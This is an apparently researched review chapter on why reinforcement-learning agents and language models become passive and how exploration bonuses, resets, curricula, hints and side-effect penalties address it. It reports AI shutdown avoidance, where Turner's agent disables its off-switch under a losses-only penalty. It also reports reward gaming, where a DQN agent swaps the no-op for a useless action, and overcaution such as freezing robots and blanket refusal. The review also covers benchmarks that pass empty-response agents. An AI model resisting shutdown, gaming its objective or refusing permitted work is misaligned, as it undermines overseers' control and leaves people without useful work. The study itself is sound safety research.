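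An agent in front of this *noisy TV* can look completely passive. If the picture changes by itself, standing still and watching may earn the most combined reward, in which case the bonus has created optimal inaction. If the agent has to press a button for each new picture, it will press the button over and over. *CIG* (2026) tests agents on this second version, where they control when the noise changes but not what appears.

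Random network distillation can also fail on random pixels, even though its target for each observation is fixed. One hundred coin-flip pixels can form about $10^{30}$ pictures, so almost every picture is new to the second network. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that the method fails in the same way as raw prediction error when its input includes the random pixels. A count-based bonus has the same weakness if each picture counts as a separate situation.

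A natural remedy is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since training can't make a coin flip more predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a method of this kind but describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. The fall is hard to measure because a single random observation can lower the error by chance. In the *Curiosity-Critic* tests, agents rewarded for the drop in error after each update spent only 14.6% of their early training in the predictable part of the environment, and 32.2% later on.

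### Sending the agent back to the start

Some agents keep moving but waste most of their time far from any reward. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, returned agents to their starting position at random moments during training. Each reset changed only the agent's position, without producing an update or altering the network's weights, unlike the network resets that researchers use to counter lost plasticity.

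One experiment used a version of Mountain Car with the valley extended on the side away from the goal, where the car could spend a long time learning nothing. Reaching the goal earned 1 and everything else earned 0. With moderate reset rates, cars reached the goal more often during training, and more of the 2,048 runs learned a good policy early. Frequent resets hurt because the car needs time to build up speed without interruption. If that takes 100 steps, the car has a 90% chance of finishing without a reset when the reset probability is 0.1% per step, but only a 37% chance when it is 1%.

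When the agent instead lost 1 point on every step, resets made little difference, and the highest reset rates slightly reduced performance. Zhou and colleagues explain that the penalty gives the learner information on every step, so finding the goal is no longer the main difficulty. A penalty per step also pushes a value learner towards untried actions if its estimates start near zero. In the ordinary valley, resets didn't help under either reward because the car reliably found the goal without them.

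In a large open grid, moderate resets sped up learning by more than they sped up a purely random search, so finding the goal more often wasn't their only benefit. Value estimates spread backwards from the goal, one situation at a time. Because resets cut off long detours, the attempts that still succeeded were more direct, and each one carried the estimates further towards the start.

None of this would help a robot that waits at its dock, since a reset would put it where it already is. The agents in the open grid moved entirely at random during training, and the cars chose actions at random at least a tenth of the time. For an agent that has stopped moving, the designer would have to start attempts somewhere more useful, as Hosu and Rebedea did by using positions from a human player's game.

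### When an essential step earns nothing

An agent may also explore a lot and still not learn a step that every solution requires. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied a game in which four agents must reach an exit past coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass. The agents earn rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but none for getting past a laser.

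Two methods for discovering subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better in this game than value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues proposed for lazy agents. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that both methods can identify subgoals only if reaching them earns a reward. MASER picks subgoals by their expected return, which fits this explanation. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, all the methods they tested solved the game.

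The timing of that reward also mattered. On a smaller map, the researchers delayed it by up to four steps after the crossing, and agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter. Discounting explains little of this, since a reward four steps later keeps 81% of its value even with $\gamma = 0.95$. A delay makes it harder for the agent to learn which action earned the reward.

The number of rewarded moves is a poor predictor of how hard a task is. In another small grid, Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four unrewarded moves, which slightly raised the share of moves that earned a reward. Agents exploring at random then found the exit less often because the removed moves had provided useful routes.

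### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the designer forces the agent along a good route and it earns less than it would by waiting, the task's own reward favors waiting. The designer has to change that reward, for example by removing or reducing a penalty for moving. Potential-based shaping would leave waiting the best choice. A novelty bonus might get the agent moving for a while, but the agent would do best to stop again when the bonus faded.

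If the good route earns more but the agent almost never takes it, the agent explores too little, and the best remedy depends on what the designer knows. If the designer knows the route, a potential based on walkable distance can guide the agent along it. If the designer knows only the necessary steps, a potential can reward those. Novelty bonuses suit a designer who knows neither, as long as the environment has no endless source of noise. Random resets suit an agent that wanders too far, but not one that stays at the start.

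An agent that keeps reaching the reward without improving may have lost the ability to learn, and more exploration won't repair its network. Protecting the network's features, as Lyle and colleagues did, is better suited to that problem. Extra rewards might still help prevent the damage, because they keep the training targets from all being zero, but none of the shaping and bonus experiments here measured whether they do.

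## Can easier tasks and hints restart learning?

A designer can reward a robot for getting closer to a ball, but often can't tell whether a language model's failed answer made any progress. In October 2025, Prakash and Buvanesh compared ways of training a model that never succeeds. They used the path-finding task on which some of their models ended up repeating characters.

Each problem lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, whose branches run outwards from a centre. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, must write out the path from the centre to the end of one named branch. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of length ten. The model never solved this version during training with any of four methods.

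### Four methods that stayed at zero

All four methods solved a version with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. Programming errors are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard version. One of the methods was Dr. GRPO, which gets no signal when every attempt fails.

Another method, VinePPO, scores each step of the reasoning by how much it changes the chance of success:

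$$A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

To estimate each value $V$, the method completes the answer three times from that point and averages the rewards. A step that raises the average from 1/3 to 2/3 has an advantage of +0.33. On the hard graphs every completion failed, so the values before and after each step were both 0, and the advantage was 0 too. Step-level rewards of this kind depend on the final answer, so they are zero whenever no completion succeeds.

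The third method, Progress Rewards, has a separate model, the *prover*, complete the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers based on models that already solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. The provers gave non-zero advantages for 50–60% of steps, but the model being trained still solved nothing, and its output often degenerated. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained, so steps that helped a prover did not help that model.

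The fourth method trains the model to get at least one of $N$ answers right. It lowers the log-probability of each wrong answer with a weight of

$$g^- = \frac{N(1-f^{N-1})}{1-f^N}$$

where $f$ is the probability of failure. Prakash and Buvanesh blame the degenerate output on weights that become large as $f$ approaches 1. With $N = 8$, however, this formula gives a weight between 7 and 8 at any failure rate. The difference at high failure rates is that almost no right answers appear to offset the damage from penalizing wrong ones. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the penalties can keep pushing the model towards nonsense indefinitely. The repeated characters appeared even on graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO can solve.

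### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems. When half of the problems were graphs with five branches of length five, the model also learned to solve the hard graphs, and one such model reached about 85% on them. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs reached about 65% on the hard graphs, so it could begin solving them without having trained on any.

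Two other mixtures failed:

- **Two branches of length five.** The model often checked only two branches before answering, which is enough on these graphs but not on graphs with ten branches.
- **Five branches of length two.** The model could look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and it showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs.

In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. In the first mixture, the model probably failed to follow the longer branches accurately, as well as checking too few of them. Two branches out of ten should include the right one a fifth of the time, so if checking too few had been the only problem, GRPO would still have had something to reinforce.

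With a mixture of all four kinds of graph, the training reward rose to 1.0. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available level of difficulty instead of guessing the right one. They tested this on one small model and one artificial task.

### When does an easier task help?

Suppose the hard task requires a skill that the easy task also uses, along with some other abilities. The chance of success is then

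$$p_{\text{hard}} = p_{\text{shared}} \times p_{\text{rest}}$$

where $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the chance of getting everything else right once the shared part is right. Training on the easy task can raise $p_{\text{shared}}$ towards 1 but leaves $p_{\text{rest}}$ unchanged. If $p_{\text{shared}}$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.1, the easy task can lift success on the hard task from 0.0001 to nearly 0.1, and more than half of all groups of eight attempts will then contain a success. With the two numbers swapped, success rises only to 0.001, and more than 99% of groups still carry no signal.

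An easier task helps if the agent sometimes succeeds at it and it teaches the skill the agent lacks for the hard task. The agent must also sometimes fail at the easier task, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task.

The five-by-five graphs plausibly met these conditions because they required the same search, repeated fewer times. If a model handles each branch correctly half the time, it gets through five branches in 3% of attempts and ten in 0.1%. If practice on five branches raises its reliability to 95% per branch, it gets through ten in 60% of attempts.

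The first condition also rules out some passive agents. Che and colleagues' model refused easy questions as well as hard ones, so its success rate on the easy ones was also close to zero. Adding more easy questions would not give such a model a learning signal until it started answering them again.

### Curricula and the temptation to quit

A *curriculum* presents tasks in order, usually from easy to hard. Verma reports that the setup that had earned zero reward for 156 steps in one run began to improve when training started with an easier task.

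Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, use a simple mathematical model to show when a curriculum is necessary. The agent chooses a number $u$ and receives

$$G(u) = g\,B_w(u - u_R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha u^2$$

The first term rewards landing near a target $u_R$. Here $B_w$ is a bell curve of width $w$, so a smaller $w$ makes the target narrower. The second term penalizes effort and is zero if the agent does nothing ($u = 0$). The constants $g$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the reward and the penalty.

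Without the penalty, the agent never quits, but it can learn very slowly. Its learning time grows roughly as $e^{d^2/2}/d^2$, where $d$ is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. Increasing $d$ from 3 to 6 makes learning about 100,000 times slower. If the reward instead changes smoothly at every distance, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, and a curriculum makes little difference.

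With the penalty, the average return can have two peaks, one near the target and one near zero. An agent that starts near zero climbs the peak near zero and stays there, which Vastola and colleagues call *quitting*. Random exploration makes the target effectively wider. In the simplest version of the model, only one peak remains once the effective width exceeds about 38% of the target's distance from zero.

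A good curriculum therefore starts with a wide target to move the agent away from zero, then narrows it. If the target narrows too early, the agent starts quitting again. The model leaves out sequences of actions and learned value estimates, so it explains how a curriculum can prevent passivity but does not predict how often one will.

### Choosing the next task automatically

The steps between tasks also have to be small enough. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent that trained directly on the hardest of six environments never solved it. Curricula that began with any of the first four environments reached 100% success. A curriculum of only the two hardest environments reached 0%, although every successful curriculum included both.

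One way to choose tasks is to measure the model's success rate on each and wait for it to rise. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a robot-control model that began with three sets of tasks, succeeding in about 2% of attempts. Its developers later added longer tasks, on which its success rate had started at 0.4%, and finally two tasks from a harder collection. The developers relied on skills from the earlier tasks to produce the first successes on the later ones.

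A *reverse curriculum* keeps the task the same but starts the agent partway through it, as Hosu and Rebedea did with saved positions in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the choice of starting point. Its controller sets the starting point separately for each version of a task. It begins with the most help and adjusts the level using a running average of successes. The final test uses new versions of the task with no help.

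### Easy problems can also get in the way

Adding easy problems doesn't always help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed on all 128 attempts at each. They trained the model on these problems alone or together with easier ones. In some runs they also added copies of the hard problems that included the beginning of a correct solution. The table shows the model's success rate on the hard problems without these partial solutions, per attempt and within 16 attempts.

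| Training problems | Without guided copies | With guided copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6%, 32.9% | 15.5%, 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 14.3%, 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 14.0%, 36.4% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving what already earns reward and slows progress on everything else. Dilution may also cause some of the harm, because 1,000 easy problems leave a smaller share of training for the hard ones.

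This result is compatible with the graph study. Before training, the maths model succeeded in 0.6% of new attempts at the hard problems, so GRPO had occasional successes to reinforce, and easy problems could distract from them. On the star graphs, there were no successes for easier problems to distract from. The effect also depends on how similar the problems are. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one slowed it much less.

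### How hint methods work

If no suitable easier problem exists, a hint can make the hard problem itself easier. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, published a method in February in which the model writes its own hints:

1. The model answers a problem several times without a hint. If any answer is right, training proceeds as usual.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model reads a reference solution and writes a short plan based on it.
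3. The model tries again with the plan in its prompt. If it still fails every time, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level.
4. GRPO compares the right and wrong answers from the hinted group and updates the model.
5. At test time the model gets no hints.

In step 4, the update must calculate the probability of each answer with the hint still in the prompt, because the hint was there when the model wrote the answer. When Liao and colleagues left the hint out of this calculation, average accuracy in one experiment was 56.5% instead of 59.2%.

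In April, Xia and colleagues added a second model that learns to write hints. It receives one of the failed answers and the reference solution, and gets a higher reward for hints that produce a mix of successes and failures. In September, *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model both to write hints and to solve problems, and gradually reduced the influence of the hinted attempts, which the paper calls *annealing*.

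The table gives average accuracy without hints. The first two methods use the same six sets of maths problems, while the third uses nine, so its rows aren't comparable with the others.

| Method | Model | Before training | GRPO | With hints in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hinting | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Self-hinting | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Self-hinting | Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
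| Learned hints | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Learned hints | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Hint annealing | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Hint annealing | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Hint annealing | Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 47.6% | 53.8% |

The gains over GRPO are consistent but mostly modest, partly because GRPO was already learning from the problems these models could sometimes solve. During GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model never solved 40.2% of the training problems. Self-hinting reduced this share to 30.0%, so many problems remained unsolved even with hints.

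Hints also add computing time. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, and learned hints took about 2.6 times as long per step. Both comparisons used the same number of training steps but not the same computing time, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap with longer training. A faster version of self-hinting, which chooses the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took only 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept part of the gain.

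### Does the skill survive without the hint?

A model could learn to finish a solution that someone else has started without learning how to start one. Xia and colleagues measure this risk with *hint reliance*, which compares the probability of a successful answer $\tau$ to question $q$ with and without the hint $h$:

$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

If $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint and $\rho_c$ is the average reliance of the successful answers, they prove that the success rate without the hint is at least

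$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

With $p_h = 0.5$, the guaranteed minimum success rate without the hint is 6.8% at a reliance of 2, but only 0.002% at a reliance of 10. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the answer, and the guarantee does not apply to that figure. Even 0.01 per token adds up to a total reliance of 10 over 1,000 tokens.

Penalizing reliance on hints still improved accuracy, from 23.7% to 24.6% for Llama and from 42.7% to 44.2% for Qwen. It also changed the hints. For one geometry problem, the hint written with the penalty was an 18-word suggestion to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The hint written without the penalty took 108 words and set up most of the algebra. The longer hint led to more successes (38% compared with 13%) but left less for the model to work out.

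Qu and colleagues tested why skills learned on problems with hints transfer to problems without them. Each hint is part of a solution, and their models often restate and re-examine it, so they practise reasoning that they could also reach without the hint. When the researchers told the model not to repeat anything from the hint, it did better on hinted problems but worse on unhinted ones.

### Do hinted attempts pull the model the wrong way?

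*Teach to Learn* reports that the gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly at right angles. When they are at right angles, an update from hinted attempts neither raises nor lowers unhinted performance, to a first approximation. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A small positive overlap between the gradients can still add up to a gain in unhinted performance over hundreds of steps.

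The accuracy results are more convincing. Using more hints per problem made the model improve faster at first and then deteriorate. When hinted attempts kept a fixed weight throughout training, accuracy on Qwen3-8B reached only 45.0%, below the 47.6% of GRPO without hints. Annealing instead multiplies their advantages by

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\ \kappa\left(\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

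where $n_0$ is the recent share of problems with no right answers, $n_1$ is the share with both right and wrong answers, and $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 5$, hinted attempts have a weight of 0.55 when these shares are 80% and 10%, but only 0.01 when they are 30% and 40%. The hints fade as the model starts to learn from its own attempts.

Learning to write hints can also interfere with learning to solve problems, since one network does both. *Teach to Learn* removes the part of each hint-writing update that points against the solving update. Accuracy was 53.8% with this correction and 51.9% without it.

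### Can this training extend what a model can solve?

All three hint methods need a reference solution for each hard problem, and curricula need a supply of tasks graded by difficulty. Models can write practice problems for themselves, but this self-play can collapse if nothing filters out the bad problems.

When Qu and colleagues trained the model directly on full human solutions, it succeeded in only 2.0% of its attempts at the hard problems, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning alone. They argue that copying a different style of reasoning disrupts the model's own.

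Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, use a problem's solution to write a series of easier questions that lead up to the original one. The model answers them all in one attempt, and a program checks each answer separately. This avoids VinePPO's problem, because an early answer can earn a reward even if every final answer is wrong. Answers after the first mistake earn nothing, so that the model can't get credit by guessing. On three hard maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.7 percentage points higher than with GRPO when given one attempt per problem, and 4.6 points higher when given 64 attempts.

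The second of those figures bears on a long-running dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving each model 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models, while a curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

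In each of the curriculum's three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The gain is therefore evidence for combining reinforcement learning with a little outside information, not for reinforcement learning alone.

Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a problem was impossible for the model. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the model may already have had a small chance of solving some of the newly solved problems. This distinction matters less for restarting learning, because a success that rare would hardly ever appear in a group of eight attempts.

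## Is a passive agent a safe agent?

Easier tasks, hints and exploration bonuses can get a passive agent acting again. This helps only if the agent's objective is right, because an agent with the wrong objective may do less harm if it stays passive.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designers choose a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers then correct their mistakes. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place wastes some time, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't undo the damage. An agent that waits usually leaves the designers free to try again, which is the main reason to treat waiting as a safe default.

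Being able to stop can also keep an agent from doing something worse. The coding agents that Chen and colleagues tested made fewer unsafe requests when they could hand a blocked task to a human.

### Measuring side effects against doing nothing

A designer can't list everything an agent shouldn't break, so some researchers penalize large changes to the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

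$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline*, often the state that would have followed if the agent had taken no action (a no-op). The measure $d$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent won't break a vase to save a few steps, but it will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

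Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, is based on the options that the agent has removed. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent could get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure averages the losses over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose an agent is in a room where only two vases can change, each intact or broken. While both are intact, the agent can reach all four combinations. Breaking one vase leaves two combinations, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

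Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies several extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns an action value $Q_i$ for each. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

An action has a large penalty if it changes how well the agent could pursue the extra goals. Random goals can work because breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. The formula compares each action with waiting, so waiting always has a penalty of zero.

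The formula penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If someone would switch the agent off while it waited, disabling the switch increases what it could achieve later. When Turner penalized only losses, the agent disabled the switch. A version that penalized both and looked several steps ahead left the switch alone, and it also got the best outcome in all four of the other grid worlds.

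### How a heavy penalty makes waiting the best choice

In most of Turner's grid worlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt. The agent can't pursue any of the extra goals after that, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. This reward is 0.33 when $\lambda = 0.67$, but −0.2 when $\lambda = 1.2$, so in the second case the agent does better by waiting.

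There may be no smaller $\lambda$ at which the agent does the task carefully. Suppose a careless method earns a reward of 1 and has a side effect of 0.5, while a careful method takes longer, earns 0.3 and has a side effect of 0.25. After the penalty, the careless method scores $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and the careful one $0.3 - 0.25\lambda$. The careless method scores higher than the careful one until $\lambda = 2.8$, but waiting, which scores 0, beats both once $\lambda$ passes 2. As the designer raises the penalty, the agent therefore switches directly from the careless method to inaction. The careful method can be the best choice only if it earns more reward per unit of side effect than the careless one.

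This trade-off also appears in the larger worlds of SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building or removing patterns of living cells, and it can destroy green patterns without affecting its reward. With a final penalty weight of 0.1, Turner's AUP agent earned 98% as much reward as a PPO agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. With a weight of 0.5 it became more cautious, and with higher weights it stopped moving.

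Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes similar experiments on three SafeLife tasks, using the score

$$75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored below zero, while an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores exactly zero. An agent with a reward of 0.5 that used all 1,000 steps would score below zero if its side effects exceeded 0.19. Inaction wasn't necessarily optimal, since a more skilful agent might have scored above zero.

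When the task was to remove patterns, small penalties made little difference. Above a weight of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only after that drop. No weight in between gave both good performance and few side effects. In the third task, finding the exit, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to avoid the fragile patterns. A heavy penalty doesn't guarantee safety, even when it reduces harm.

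### When waiting does the damage

Inaction is a poor default when something needs regular attention. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) simulated six machine bearings that wear out and a crew that can service one per step. Each service costs 25, and each working bearing costs 1 per step to run. The researchers tested five penalties for a failure, between 100 and 10,000.

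The DQN agent learned to do almost no maintenance, and in most settings all six bearings failed. A planning program that had to avoid failures kept all of them working for the full 8,000 steps, at a total cost of 49,176.

Without maintenance, the bearings cost 7,534 to run until they fail, plus six failure penalties. This total is lower than the planner's whenever the penalty is below about 6,940, so doing nothing was cheaper at four of the five penalty levels. This happens because a failed bearing costs nothing to run, and the formula leaves out the value of the work a bearing does. Under such an objective, a stopped factory would be the cheaper outcome.

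Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting caused the collapse. The shortest bearing life is 515 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10,000 that far away counts for only about 57. But the agent could see how much life each bearing had left, and just before a failure the penalty is hardly discounted. A repair then costs 25 plus about 100 in discounted running costs. Under the agent's discounted training objective, last-minute repairs were therefore worthwhile at every penalty level except 100, and the agent was wrong not to make them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as exploration and errors in the value estimates, may have contributed.

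They then prohibited the no-op whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. The agent then had to service a bearing but could choose which one. With a failure penalty of 100, DQN's failures fell only from six to five, while its cost rose from 8,134 to 33,703. That is exactly what it would cost to service the longest-lived bearing 853 times while the other five wore out. The agent had apparently replaced the no-op with another action that did almost nothing useful.

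The rule worked better for PPO. With a failure penalty of 5,000, the rule reduced PPO's average number of failures from 2.6 to zero but raised its cost from 47,427 to 58,846. Multiplying the failure penalty by ten during training had no consistent effect on either agent.

Mobile robots can also be too cautious. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition of the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a complex environment judges every way forward unsafe and stops. The paper argues that the problem also appears in thinner crowds as excessive caution, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection.

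One reason a robot freezes in a crowd is uncertainty about where people will go. If the robot allows for everything each person might do, the possible paths together block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot must also account for people cooperating with it. In a crowded corridor, a gap may open only once the robot starts to move.

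In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) tested robots in a simulated area three metres square. They measured collisions, the share of time the robot spent nearly motionless, and the share of attempts in which it reached its goal without a collision. ORCA, a method that calculates safe velocities from geometry, reached the goal without a collision in 95.2% of attempts with 11 pedestrians but only 74.8% with 21, and it froze more often as the crowd grew. The success rate of the researchers' trained robot fell from 96.2% to 86.4%, and it was frozen less than 1% of the time.

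Zhang and colleagues warn that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze. They therefore added a potential-based reward for keeping a suitable distance from people, and reduced its weight in dense crowds so that it wouldn't outweigh progress towards the goal. With 21 pedestrians, this raised collision-free success from 79.6% to 86.4%. The comparison supports the extra reward, but they didn't vary the size of the collision penalty, so it doesn't test their warning.

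### What counts as doing nothing?

A side-effect penalty depends on what the designer takes as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices.

| Baseline | The agent's effects are measured against | Behaviour this can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Taking a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back to break |
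| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Causing harm freely whenever a no-op would have caused the same harm |

In the second case, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a side effect at every later step. The agent can end the penalty by breaking the vase after collecting the reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their grid worlds, the stepwise baseline avoided both offsetting and interference with the sushi.

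The stepwise baseline has a different weakness. Suppose a car is on a winding road and will soon crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define competent driving, which a general method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same problem arises with worn bearings. If the baseline is a no-op, the agent isn't penalized for letting a bearing fail for lack of maintenance, because the bearing would have failed in the baseline too. AUP may even penalize the repair, because a working bearing changes what the agent could achieve. Relative reachability wouldn't penalize it, since it counts only lost options.

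The stepwise baseline can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator to fetch some milk. At the next step, the open door is part of the baseline. AUP can then penalize the robot for closing the door, because closing it changes what would have happened under a no-op, and doing so doesn't cancel any penalty for opening it. The designer therefore wants the robot to do some offsetting, such as closing the door it opened.

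The formula can also underestimate delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only extra goal is to stay on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250. Waiting one step before disabling it makes the goal worth 249, so the formula gives a difference of only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with continuing to wait gives a difference of nearly 250, but this requires a model of the environment. Turner's version without such a model left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those values it no longer completed its task.

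### What developers say about refusal

A language model's closest equivalent to a no-op is refusing a request. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a few absolute limits that a model can always respect by refusing. It also states that refusal isn't automatically safe in other respects and that excessive caution has real downsides.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes the company's guidance for its models around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, while care includes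 doing work that people can rely on. A model that refused everything would cross none of those boundaries, but it would fail to do what people intend or to provide work they can rely on.

OpenAI already held this position in its *Model Spec* (2025), which listed useful models and the prevention of serious harm among its goals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the updated version similar in philosophy and practice, but criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to difficult cases. This matters for refusal because a model needs little guidance on requests that are clearly harmless or dangerous.

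### How tests can reward doing nothing

These documents set out what developers want, but a developer who uses a poor test may not notice that a model has become passive. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, has agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right outcome is to leave the database as it was.

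*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. On the shop tasks, where fewer requests are impossible, the empty agent passed 6%. When it passed, it left the database in the right state, but it hadn't looked up the ticket, checked the rules or told the customer anything.

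Some newer models have also scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. On 50 airline tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 scored 20%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. These totals combine possible and impossible requests, so they don't show that GPT-5 was less useful than an agent that does nothing. An agent that handled 60% of the possible requests correctly but mishandled every impossible one would score about 37%.

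The grading rule still seems to have been in use in early 2026. In January, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) described success as reaching the expected database state and giving the customer any required information. In February, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) described the same database check. Individual tasks may have changed, but this kind of check can't by itself distinguish a justified refusal from an empty response.

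τ-bench isn't the only benchmark with this problem. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading the answers accepted an empty reply to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

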